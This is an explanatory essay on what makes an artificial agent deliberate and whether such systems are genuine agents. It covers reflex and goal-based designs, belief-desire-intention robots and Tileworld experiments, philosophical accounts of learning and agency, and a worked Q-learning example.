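# Deliberating artificial agents: how they are defined and whether they are genuine agents

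## What it means to be more than pre-programmed

A deliberating artificial agent is a machine or program that considers possible actions before it acts, and whose consideration affects what it does. For example, a chess program may work through several moves and the likely replies before it plays one. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about what separates such a system from one that only executes fixed rules. Some of the disagreement is about the machines, and some is about what words mean, especially "agent" and "pre-programmed".

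In AI, little is required for something to count as an agent. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a standard textbook, apply the term to anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists worms, thermostats, companies and countries among its examples. Russell and Norvig regard the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They call even a clock an agent, though a degenerate one, because its surroundings do not affect what it does.

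A thermostat does slightly better than a clock because it responds to its surroundings. In a simple one, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, which closes a circuit and starts the heating. The device doesn't represent a warmer room or compare heating with not heating. AI researchers use the term "reflex agent" for a system like this, whose current input directly triggers its output. The thermostat lacks deliberation, which is an internal process that considers possible actions before one of them happens and affects which one does.

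### The wasp at the burrow

Animals can look like thermostats too, and the standard example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold. She goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, she did this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story that way in 1963 and compared the wasp's routine to computer subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that seems almost intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett returned to the wasp over some thirty years, partly to ask whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

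The evidence for the story is weaker than its retellings suggest. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who in 1879 reported forty repetitions with one wasp. But when Fabre tested a second colony of the same species, the wasps stopped repeating the routine, the first of them after two or three rounds. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on a related species around 1900, and their wasp broke the routine every time. On one day she dragged the prey straight in after the fifth removal, on the next day after the fourth, and on the last day after she had put it back at the door and run inside seven times. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, gave Fabre's result and the Peckhams' in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge included only Fabre's.

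Later, more careful work did not support the anecdote. Keijzer describes a 1985 study in which Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen spots around the burrow, one after another. Twelve wasps inspected the burrow all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons. Brockmann also thought the repetition was useful, since prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had noticed in 1959 that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so for them the "superfluous" inspection is part of how they get the prey in.

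A count of twelve wasps against ten is a poor basis for calling the wasps' behavior rigid, and it doesn't prove deliberation either. A wasp whose tendency to inspect weakened with each repetition would also eventually break out of the routine, without having considered anything.

Keijzer offers a hypothesis about why people keep telling the wasp story anyway. Humans sort things into agents and non-agents quickly and intuitively, and one cue seems to be control. In an experiment he cites, displays that normally looked alive to people stopped looking alive once the viewers could start them at will. The wasp in the anecdote has come under an experimenter's complete control, and so she seems to turn from an agent into a mechanism. If he is right, this impression depends on who controls her and is weak evidence about what goes on inside her. The same caution applies to computer programs, which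 are nearly always under someone's control.

### Three meanings of "pre-programmed"

"Pre-programmed" may mean that a designer wrote each of a system's responses in advance, or that a designer wrote only the rule by which the system learns its responses. It may also mean that the system's internal state and input together determine its output, regardless of what produced that state.

A very small program shows how these come apart. It controls a machine with two levers, one of which pays out a coin and the other nothing. The program stores one number for each lever, and both start at 0.5. It always pulls the lever with the higher number, and the left one in a tie. After each pull it moves that lever's number halfway towards the result, which counts as 1 for a coin and 0 for none:

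new number = old number + ½ × (result − old number)

Suppose only the right lever pays. The program pulls left, gets nothing, and the left number drops to 0.25. It then pulls right, gets a coin, and the right number rises to 0.75. If nothing changes, it will keep pulling right. If somebody now swaps the levers, the program pulls right twice and gets nothing, so the right number falls to 0.375 and then to 0.1875. On the next turn it pulls left and gets a coin.

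Nobody wrote "pull right" into this program, and the same code would have settled on the left lever in a room where that lever paid from the start. So the program is not pre-programmed in the sense that a designer wrote each response, but it is in other senses. A designer wrote the halving rule, the starting numbers and the tie-break, and decided that coins count as good. The program will also pull the same levers in the same order if it is restarted with the same payouts. Connecting the tie-break to a radioactive source would end that exact repetition, but the program would still be just as much its designer's work. Philosophers have long disputed whether free will requires this sort of chance, and the program's ability to learn does not settle the question.

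### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The complaint that a machine only does what somebody tells it to do is older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century mechanical design, would have been a programmable computer fed by punched cards. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on the Engine with her own commentary, *Notes by the Translator*. She explained what the machine could do and warned against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" (reprinted in *Ada Lovelace*, 2012), but that it could do anything people knew how to instruct it to do.

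Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in 1950. He noted that her sentence about the Analytical Engine does not contain the word "only", which later versions of the objection add. He thought her view was reasonable given the evidence she had. But the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it imitate any other discrete-state machine. If any such machine could think for itself, the Engine could have done so too.

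In his main reply, Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly through signals of reward and punishment. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Turing had tried this on one machine and taught it a few things, though he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a machine simply carrying out a person's orders.

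Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules of operation if those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever its history. He answered that learning changes only other, temporary rules. In the lever program, "pull right" is a temporary rule, while the halving rule never changes.

This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks that a programmer must have written every response. It does not answer a weaker form of the objection, that a machine originates nothing because a person still sets its permanent rules and decides what counts as a reward. A defender of machines can point out that people do not choose what they start with either; Turing himself traced the adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience. The strength of this comparison depends on whether an agent's goals have to be its own, and Turing did not argue that point.

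Turing distinguished being determined from being predictable. He had a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. An observer's inability to predict what a system will do is therefore very weak evidence about whether it deliberates.

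### Reward, policy, value, model

Turing's rewards and punishments are closely related to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns which actions to take from numerical rewards it receives after acting. Four of its terms recur often, and the lever program illustrates three of them.

The *reward* is the number the program receives after an action, here 1 or 0. The *policy* is the rule, fixed or learned, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At any moment, the lever program's policy gives probability 1 to the lever with the higher stored number and 0 to the other. A *value* is an estimate of how much reward to expect from an action or a situation, so the two stored numbers are values. In longer tasks, the estimate includes later rewards. For example, a chess move that captures nothing may have a high value because it tends to lead to a win.

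A *model* is whatever in the system predicts what the environment will do, including how it will respond to the system's actions. The lever program has no model, because it stores only how rewarding the right lever has been, not what pulling it does. Researchers call it model-free control when a system chooses by stored values alone. In model-based control, the system predicts the outcomes of actions and evaluates them.

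### From reflex to utility

A table that lists an action for every possible history of inputs could in principle specify any agent's behaviour. Russell and Norvig calculate that a table for playing chess would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, and that an agent running on such a table would be lost as soon as its environment changed unexpectedly. They then describe four increasingly sophisticated designs that avoid the table, and use an automated taxi to show what each adds.

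The simplest design is the reflex agent. When the camera image of an automated taxi shows that the car in front is braking, a rule makes the taxi brake too. This works only when the current image contains enough information to choose the right action. With older cars, the taxi may have to compare two successive frames to tell brake lights from ordinary tail lights, and a car in the next lane is invisible whenever the driver is not looking in the mirror. The next design therefore keeps a record of the state of the world and updates it using information about how traffic moves by itself and how the taxi's own manoeuvres affect the world. This information already amounts to a model, but the taxi uses it only to work out the current situation, and a fixed rule still selects the action.

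A goal-based agent instead uses the same information to predict where turning left, turning right and going straight on at a junction would lead, and it takes the option that gets the passenger to the destination. Since many routes do that, a utility-based agent also assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. With these numbers, it can trade speed against safety and weigh how much an outcome matters against how likely it is.

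Deliberation begins with the goal-based taxi. Russell and Norvig explain that the designer of a reflex agent has worked out the correct action beforehand, so it was the designer who considered the alternatives, before the journey began. When it rains, a goal-based taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the driving that depends on braking changes accordingly, whereas the designer of a reflex taxi would have to rewrite many rules.

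Deliberation has little to do with learning. The lever program learns without ever comparing predicted outcomes, while a route planner with a factory-installed map and a fixed search procedure compares many of them and may never learn anything. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They give the example of a clock whose maker foresaw its owner's trip to Australia and built in a six-hour correction for the right day. The intelligence, they say, seems to belong to the maker. By that standard the lever program is more autonomous than the route planner, although only the route planner deliberates. Some philosophers make learning a condition of agency, so the machines they favour are to some extent different from those favoured by defenders of planning.

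### Two uses of "agent"

Many philosophers would not call any of these taxis an agent in the sense that interests them. The gap was the subject of a symposium in May 2026 organised by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, which Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, summarised. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher, told the meeting that agency in philosophy involves interacting with an environment, adapting to it and directing oneself, by which he meant pursuing one's own ends. Computer scientists, he said, typically mean a system that performs goal-directed tasks with external tools, reasoning processes and real-time information. Such systems interact and adapt, but other people assign their goals. (His description of computer science is itself narrower than the textbooks', since a thermostat has no tools and does no reasoning.)

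Other speakers used different criteria for agency. Xabier Barandiaran argued that genuine agents actively maintain themselves and that outcomes matter to them. This is true of living organisms but, he thinks, not of current AI, which he suggested calling "intelligence without agency". Anandi Hattiangadi denied that large language models have the beliefs, desires and intentions that agency normally involves. Jeff Sebo preferred to distinguish kinds of agency rather than ask whether AI systems are "really" agents. In his account, minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour and some adaptive autonomy, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds reflection on those beliefs and desires. He also warned against holding machines to stricter standards than humans, since biology and upbringing shape humans too. Facal's summary gives each talk only a few paragraphs,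 so it is better evidence of how people use the word "agent" than of who is right.

This raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether deliberation is reasoning from beliefs and plans, a learned form of control, a simulation in memory, a search through predicted consequences, or a capacity to adapt when conditions change. The second is whether a system that deliberates is a genuine agent, meaning that the agency belongs to the system itself and is more than a convenient way for observers to describe it. Someone could accept that a route planner deliberates and still deny that it is an agent. On Barandiaran's view, a bacterium could be an agent without deliberating.

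## Deliberation as reasoning from beliefs, goals and plans

The classical definition in AI treats deliberation as a kind of reasoning. In a 1995 survey of the field, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings called an agent deliberative if it holds an explicit model of the world and decides what to do by reasoning over that model. "Explicit" means the program stores statements such as "the east door is open" in a form that its other parts can look up, combine and correct. A thermostat stores no such statements, and the lever program stores only two numbers.

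The main advantage of this definition is that engineers can check whether a system deliberated. If the system considered an alternative, that alternative was in its memory before it acted, and an engineer can look for it there. The engineer can also change one stored statement and see whether all the actions that depend on it change sensibly. The definition also fits the way people explain each other's actions, such as saying that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Such an explanation is much closer to literally true of a program that derives an action from a stored belief and goal than of a thermostat that "wants" a warm room.

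The problem is that reasoning takes time. Georgeff and Lansky (1987) wrote that the usual planning program of their day worked out an entire course of action before starting to act. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, objected that the designers of such programs assumed the world would not change during planning. They objected similarly to decision theory, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. No real agent can recompute expected utilities at every instant, and the longer it spends on the calculation, the more likely the world is to change before it finishes.

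### What intentions are for

The philosopher Michael Bratman had already worked out a theory of human planning in which intentions have a role that beliefs and desires can't fill alone. In a passage that Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote in their lecture slides, he explains that his desire to play basketball this afternoon is only one influence on what he will do and competes with his other desires. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled and he normally stops weighing the pros and cons.

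In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman adds that settled plans raise the question of how to carry them out and rule out some of the possible answers. Suppose a woman has decided to read a certain book today. She has to work out whether to get it from the library or from a bookshop, but she doesn't need to survey everything else she could do with the day. If she has also decided to attend a meeting after lunch, she can ignore any shop she couldn't get back from in time. She can also take her attendance for granted when she plans the rest of the afternoon.

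Plans save her this effort only if they are fairly stable, meaning that she doesn't keep reconsidering them. They should also be partial, because she can't foresee every detail. She can decide to buy the book and leave open which route to take and how to pay. Bratman and his colleagues require her plans to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and leaving details open makes this easier. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan simply to buy it.

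### A robot at a locked door

Bratman and colleagues turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. Researchers call such designs belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures because the program represents its beliefs, desires and intentions separately.

Consider a delivery robot that is taking a parcel to room 12, where it is due by noon. The robot's plan is to go down the corridor, through the east door and on to the room. At 11:40 it reaches the east door, which is locked. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out a control loop for BDI agents in 2001. With the filter from the 1988 design added, the robot would go through it like this:

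1. *Perceive.* The robot pushes the door, and its sensors register that the door doesn't move.
2. *Revise beliefs.* The program replaces "the east door is open" with "the east door is locked".
3. *Decide whether to reconsider.* The current plan cannot work if the new belief is true, so the program reconsiders. If the sensors had registered only a different poster on the wall, it would have gone straight to step 8.
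4. *Generate options.* The program finds three ways to get the parcel through: the west door, the goods lift, and waiting for a porter who arrives with a key at noon. A separate component that looks for opportunities adds recharging at a nearby socket, which takes half an hour.
5. *Filter.* Waiting for the porter or recharging would make the parcel late, so the program drops both options.
6. *Weigh and commit.* The west door takes six minutes. The lift takes four but often breaks down. The program chooses the west door and adopts the intention to go that way.
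7. *Plan.* It works out a list of moves that leads through the west door to room 12.
8. *Act.* It carries out the first move and returns to step 1.

The program never compares delivering the parcel with everything else the robot could do that morning. The robot still intends to deliver it after finding the door locked, which keeps the number of options small. The 1988 design also includes a filter override, a list of conditions under which the program considers an option even though it conflicts with existing plans. A fire alarm would be an obvious condition for this robot.

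BDI researchers sometimes use "deliberation" more narrowly. In his textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge uses it only for deciding what to achieve and calls deciding how to achieve it means-ends reasoning. In the broader sense, the robot deliberates when it makes either kind of decision.

### Bold and cautious agents

Step 3 is the hard one. Bratman and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary repair robot called Rosie, which arrives to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer screen. In one scenario, Rosie finds that somebody has turned the contrast off. Reconsidering the plan is worthwhile here, because turning a knob is far cheaper than fitting a tube. In another, the old tube can be repaired, which would be slightly better than replacing it, but working this out takes more time than the improvement is worth.

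No design can get every such case right. A robot that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would need to have the answer before it started, and Bratman and colleagues point out that it might as well switch to the new option without deliberating. They call the robot cautious when it reopens a plan because of a conflicting option and bold when it carries on regardless. The designer can only adjust how sensitive the override is. Making it less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but causes the robot to miss more worthwhile changes, and making it more sensitive has the opposite effect.

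Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by filling holes with tiles. Holes and obstacles appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets. They compared bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. In Wooldridge's summary, the bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agents tended to do better, because they could drop doomed intentions and take new opportunities.

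Later experiments make the second half of that summary look too general. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to maintain its fuel supply and could earn extra points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She ran 7,854 trials of 80,000 clock ticks each, with 51 trials for each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. The t statistic, which compares a difference with the scatter in the data, was 1.1 at the slowest rate (1), 7.0 at a rate of 20, and 0.7 at the fastest (60).

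According to Pollack, commitment helps little in a slow world because there is plenty of time to think. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking hurts an agent more, but so does missing an opportunity, which eventually reduces the advantage of commitment. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

Schut and Wooldridge did find conditions in which a cautious agent did better than a bold one. Their agents scored by reaching holes on a grid, over 15,000 time steps and 25 trials. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in worlds that changed slowly, and the cautious one overtook it at a rate of change of about 28, on a scale from 1 to 80. But when each plan took four time steps to make, the cautious agent suffered most, because it made a new plan before every move. How often an agent should reconsider therefore seems to depend on how long planning takes as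 well as on how fast the world changes.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an agent that adjusts its own commitment. It roughly estimates how close a better target might be by dividing the average distance to any point on the grid by the number of new holes it expects since it last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 steps and two new holes are due, the estimate is 5. The agent then carries on towards a hole 4 steps away but reconsiders if its hole is 7 steps away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it only roughly equalled the bold agent's score, though it needed fewer moves. However, Schut and Wooldridge gave it the statistics on how often holes appear, so it did not have to learn them.

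These results are about how to design a machine, and they don't obviously carry over to people. Bratman separated the two projects, conjecturing that a less restricted form of consequentialism (evaluation by results) might suit the design of a planner with limited resources better than it suits a theory of rationality for reflective people.

### Brooks's robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the idea that an intelligent machine needs a central model to reason over. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He had built them from parallel layers, each connecting perception directly to action. He calls such a robot "a collection of competing behaviors" and holds that only an observer attributes central control to it (quoted in the blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug*, 2013).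 Others had also become disillusioned with planning. *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* traces the rise of reactive systems to evidence that planning from scratch was computationally intractable.

A design by Luc Steels, which Wooldridge describes, shows how much can be done this way. Several vehicles have to collect rock samples on a distant planet, with no map and no way to send each other messages. Each vehicle follows five rules in a fixed order of priority:

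1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples at the base, drop them.
3. If carrying samples elsewhere, head towards the base's radio signal.
4. If there is a sample, pick it up.
5. Otherwise, move at random.

Since the rocks lie in clusters, Steels also made loaded vehicles drop two radioactive crumbs at a time on their way home. An empty vehicle that finds the crumbs follows them outwards and picks some of them up. Trails to rich spots therefore get stronger, and trails to exhausted ones disappear. The fleet moves to wherever the rocks are, although no vehicle stores a plan or a map.

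A defender of the classical definition can accept all of this. The vehicles are evidence that flexible behaviour doesn't require deliberation, so flexibility is a poor test for it. But their flexibility doesn't show that they deliberate. When two rules apply at once, the vehicle follows the one that Steels ranked higher in advance, without comparing what would happen next under each.

The vehicles also depend on nearby information, such as an obstacle, a signal or a crumb. Wooldridge's main worry is that purely reactive agents act on local information and so take a short-term view. The delivery robot, standing at the east door, has to choose the west one, which its sensors can't detect from there. Wooldridge also worries that engineers can find out how the layers will interact only by trial and error, and that this gets much harder with more than about ten layers.

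The two sides are closer than this suggests. In another article, Brooks reported that work in his tradition had come to use representations, plans and goals, though without a central, symbolic store of them. This is a problem for Wooldridge and Jennings's definition if "explicit model" has to mean one central collection of sentence-like statements. A robot whose knowledge was spread over several components could still compare possible actions before taking one, and it would be odd to deny that it deliberated just because its knowledge wasn't stored in one place.

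### Who writes the plans?

Another objection is that in many BDI systems a designer writes the plans. Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), for example, works out how to reach its goals using a supplied library of plans. Engineers have applied it to fault diagnosis on the space shuttle and air traffic management at Sydney airport, so the approach works. But a sceptic can say that the designer did the thinking beforehand, as with a reflex agent, and that the delivery robot merely looked up "if a door is locked, try another door".

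Bratman and colleagues' account supports a reply. They distinguish the recipes that an agent knows from the plans that it has adopted, and they suggest that the library is a set of beliefs about which actions have which effects under which conditions. People also get most of their recipes from others, but someone who cooks from a book still decides what to make tonight, given the guests, the time and the contents of the fridge. Similarly, the robot's designer may have written one recipe for using the west door and another for using the lift, but the program decided which to use at 11:40 with this parcel. It did so by comparing the two using its current beliefs and commitments, which a reflex agent does not do.

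This answers the charge that the robot doesn't deliberate, but much of the complaint about pre-programming remains. If the library contains no recipe for locked doors, the robot is stuck. A planner that searches combinations of basic actions might find a solution nobody had written down, but it would still rely on its designer's description of those actions. In the 1988 design, the designer also decides which events are important enough to override the filter. Even Schut and Wooldridge's self-adjusting agent chooses its level of commitment using a formula they wrote.

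### Does an intention end deliberation?

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymous abstract for a 2026 conference, draws on model-based reinforcement learning to challenge Bratman's account of human planning. It disputes the claims that intentions come before planning and end deliberation, and that forming an intention switches a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. It argues instead that planning is simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a learned model of the environment, and that choosing an end is part of planning.

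The delivery robot illustrates the difference. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points minus one for each minute it takes, and recharging is worth 5. With the east door open, delivery takes two minutes and is worth 8, so the robot delivers. With the door locked, the best route takes six minutes and delivery is worth only 4, so a robot that simulates everything recharges instead. It chooses its end and its means in one calculation, whereas the BDI robot dropped recharging at step 5 without calculating its value.

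The abstract's evidence comes from earlier experiments with multi-stage tasks, in which the first choice affects which second choices are likely to become available. People change their first choices when those probabilities or the later rewards change, which suggests that they use a model to look ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that people always settle on an end before thinking about means. It is weaker evidence about plans for next week or next year, because a short task with a few choices gives people little reason to commit far in advance.

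Bratman's claim that intentions end deliberation is also narrower than it appears in the abstract. According to the 1988 paper, people often decide on an end and leave the means for later deliberation. Someone who intends to buy a book, for example, has settled whether to buy it but still has to decide where. They may even reconsider whether to buy it if something important enough comes up.

His main argument for intentions still holds, because simulation also takes time. The robot gains one point by recalculating everything at the locked door, but it may lose more than that while it calculates. Something has to determine when it stops simulating and how long it keeps to the result, and a result that it keeps to for a while functions much like an intention. Van Zee and Icard have expressed this problem in the mathematics that reinforcement learning uses. They described Tileworld as a Markov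 decision process, a formal model of situations, actions, probabilities and rewards, and developed several strategies for when an agent in it should reconsider its intentions.

The experiments also aren't evidence against Bratman's standards for good planning, such as consistency. Someone who plans to be in two cities at the same time has made a mistake, whether or not she used simulation to form her plans.

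## Learning as the source of an agent's own control

The delivery robot compared the west door with the lift, but a designer had written its recipes, its map and the rule for when it should reconsider. Some philosophers think a system like this lacks something more basic than deliberation. In their view, behaviour belongs to a system only if the system learned to control it. They are describing minimal agency, the least a system needs to count as acting at all, so they don't require reflection, consciousness or explicit reasons.

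### Dretske's bird

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed an influential version of this view in the 1980s and 1990s. He held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning is what puts thought in charge. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that a type of output has to meet in Dretske's theory:

1. The system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its environment.
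2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

Dretske's theory applies to a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some, and they taste good. Gradually a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would usually have brought no food and the connection would not have formed, so the third condition holds.

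Dretske says that the visual state now represents red pellets, and even that the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it. This belief causes the pecking because of what it is about. The state's link to red pellets gives the belief its content and also helps explain why the state came to control the beak.

In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske separates triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Similarly, events in the bird's nervous system trigger each peck, while its history with red pellets explains why those events lead to pecking rather than something else. Biological explanations and explanations from beliefs can therefore both be correct.

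### Could evolution or design do the same?

Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, objected that it isn't clear why learning has to set up the connection, since evolution or a designer could set up the same one. Suppose an engineer builds a mechanical bird and wires it so that a certain camera state makes it peck at red pellets from the first day. The engineer chose that state because it correlates with red pellets, so the correlation helps explain the wiring here too.

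One reply to Dennett is that plants and thermostats would count as agents without the learning requirement. Dretske's own example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change, but few people would say that thought governs the colour of its flowers. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it seems weak because anyone who shares Dennett's doubt could exclude the plant for some other reason, such as its simplicity.

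A better reply uses Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy. The mechanical bird's wiring reflects what the engineer knew about pellets, while the living bird's connection reflects what happened to the bird. Butlin thinks this reply helps but is not a full defence of the learning requirement. He grants Dretske the requirement to examine the rest of the theory.

In 1993, Dretske argued from the requirement that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. But as the lever program shows, an engineer can build a program and then leave it to learn, so Dretske seems to confuse who made a system with what shaped its behaviour afterwards.

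### Räz's argument from control

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, gives a more direct reason to require learning. He argues that agency requires control, and that a system has control only if the mechanism that leads to its actions is its own. A system comes to own such a mechanism by learning, so agency requires learning. Räz accepts that a newborn baby is therefore not yet an agent, and that it becomes one by acting on the world and finding out what succeeds.

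Most of the disagreement is likely to be about ownership. Räz supports the ownership step by comparing simple programs in a game where a defender has to block an attacker, who shows a left or right arrow before each move. One program uses projective simulation, a learning model in which the input starts a random walk through memory that ends in an action. At first the program is equally likely to go left or right, whichever arrow it receives. Each successful block makes it more likely to repeat the same response to the same arrow.

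Räz denies that the program's first move is an action, because the designers set the structure and the probabilities, and a random generator picked the move. After many rounds, the probabilities are neither the designers' choice nor random, and he concludes that they are up to the program. He contrasts this program with one that has the correct responses wired in and one that always chooses at random, neither of which can acquire a mechanism of its own.

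However, the probabilities could also be up to someone else. A trainer who wants the program to go left at a right arrow can simply reward it for doing so. The designers won't have written that response, but the trainer will have controlled what the program learned almost as firmly as if they had. Räz's comparison therefore shows that learning takes some control away from the designers more clearly than it shows that the program gains it. (Whether it matters who sets the reward is part of the dispute about whether an agent's goals must be its own.)

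### Why a history is not enough

A system's behaviour can depend on its past even if the system hasn't learned in the way Räz requires. He shows this by reversing the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds. In the simulations he cites, one version of the learning program fell from over 90% successful blocks to under 10%, then recovered by learning. The wired program would fall from 100% to zero and stay there.

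Räz then improves the wired program. For each arrow, it tries one response, repeats it if rewarded, and switches to the other if not. This program copes with the reversal, and its responses depend on what happened before. But Räz still doesn't consider it an agent, because its designers anticipated every possible history and fixed its response to each. He calls it a database. In a real learner, he says, the mechanism that produces the action must itself be able to change through interaction with the environment.

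This line is hard to draw in such a small game. The improved program does change the response it stores for each arrow, and the projective simulation program updates its probabilities by a fixed rule that its designers wrote. In Turing's terms, both programs change their temporary rules while following permanent ones.

The difference is much clearer in a maze. Räz considers a program that stores the shortest path to every possible target. On a grid of *n* by *n* squares it needs *n*² − 1 paths, and if any square may contain a wall, the number of possible mazes roughly doubles with each extra square. Such a table soon becomes as impractical as Russell and Norvig's table for chess. Räz also describes simulations in a maze where the shortest path had 14 steps. Learning programs that had not been given the path took several hundred steps to find the target at first and about 15 after training.

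This suggests that learning and mere dependence on history differ in degree, depending on how much of the solution the designers worked out beforehand. Räz himself says that designers hand over control gradually, and he notes that they still determine the basic program's learning rule and memory structure.

Räz also accepts that whether a program is an agent can depend on its environment. If the arrows keep coming in new colours and the program treats each coloured arrow as new, it will choose at random forever, so he calls it only a potential agent. The same is true of a program that responds so slowly that its environment changes before it can learn anything. This is awkward for a theory of ownership, since the program's internal workings may be exactly the same in an environment where it succeeds.

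### AlexNet has no goal

Butlin thinks Dretske's theory requires too little. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet receives an image and gives each category a probability. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. Over many images, the network gets better at giving the correct category the highest probability.

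AlexNet seems to meet all three conditions. Some pattern of activity inside it may correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, the network learns to output "panda" when the pattern occurs. But AlexNet doesn't pursue any goal. It has the function of classifying images, but things that aren't agents, such as the heart, also have functions.

Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN receives the screen's pixels and the score, and outputs the moves a human player could make. AlexNet learns by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output and the output doesn't affect which image comes next. DQN learns by reinforcement learning. Its feedback shows how the score changed after a move, but not which move was best, and each move affects what appears on the screen next.

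This makes DQN's task harder, because a move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a part of the game where many points are available.

### How credit passes back

DQN's solution is based on Q-learning. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the program's estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the program adjusts this estimate in proportion to the temporal-difference error:

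*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward the program has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimated value there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the error is positive, things have turned out better than the program estimated, so the program raises its estimate.

The program can learn before it knows the final result. Haas explains this in *Reinforcement learning* with a weather forecast. Suppose Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and Tuesday's gives only 60%. The forecaster can then lower Monday's prediction without waiting to see whether it rains.

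Now imagine a program in a hall with a button and a door. The button pays 2 coins and ends the round. Opening the door pays nothing but leads to a back room, where pulling a lever pays 10 coins and ends the round. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and let the program move each estimate halfway towards its new target, which means adding half the error. While exploring, it happens to go through the door in three rounds:

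| Round | Action | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open door | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Pull lever | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Open door | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | Pull lever | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Open door | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | Pull lever | 10 + 0 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

In the first round, the program learns something about the lever but nothing about the door. In the second, opening the door leads to a situation that now has a positive estimated value, so the program raises its estimate for the door to 2.25, which is higher than the button's estimate can ever be. From then on, whenever the program picks the action with the highest estimate, it will open the door, although the button gives a larger immediate reward. With enough rounds, the estimates approach 10 for the lever and 9 for the door.

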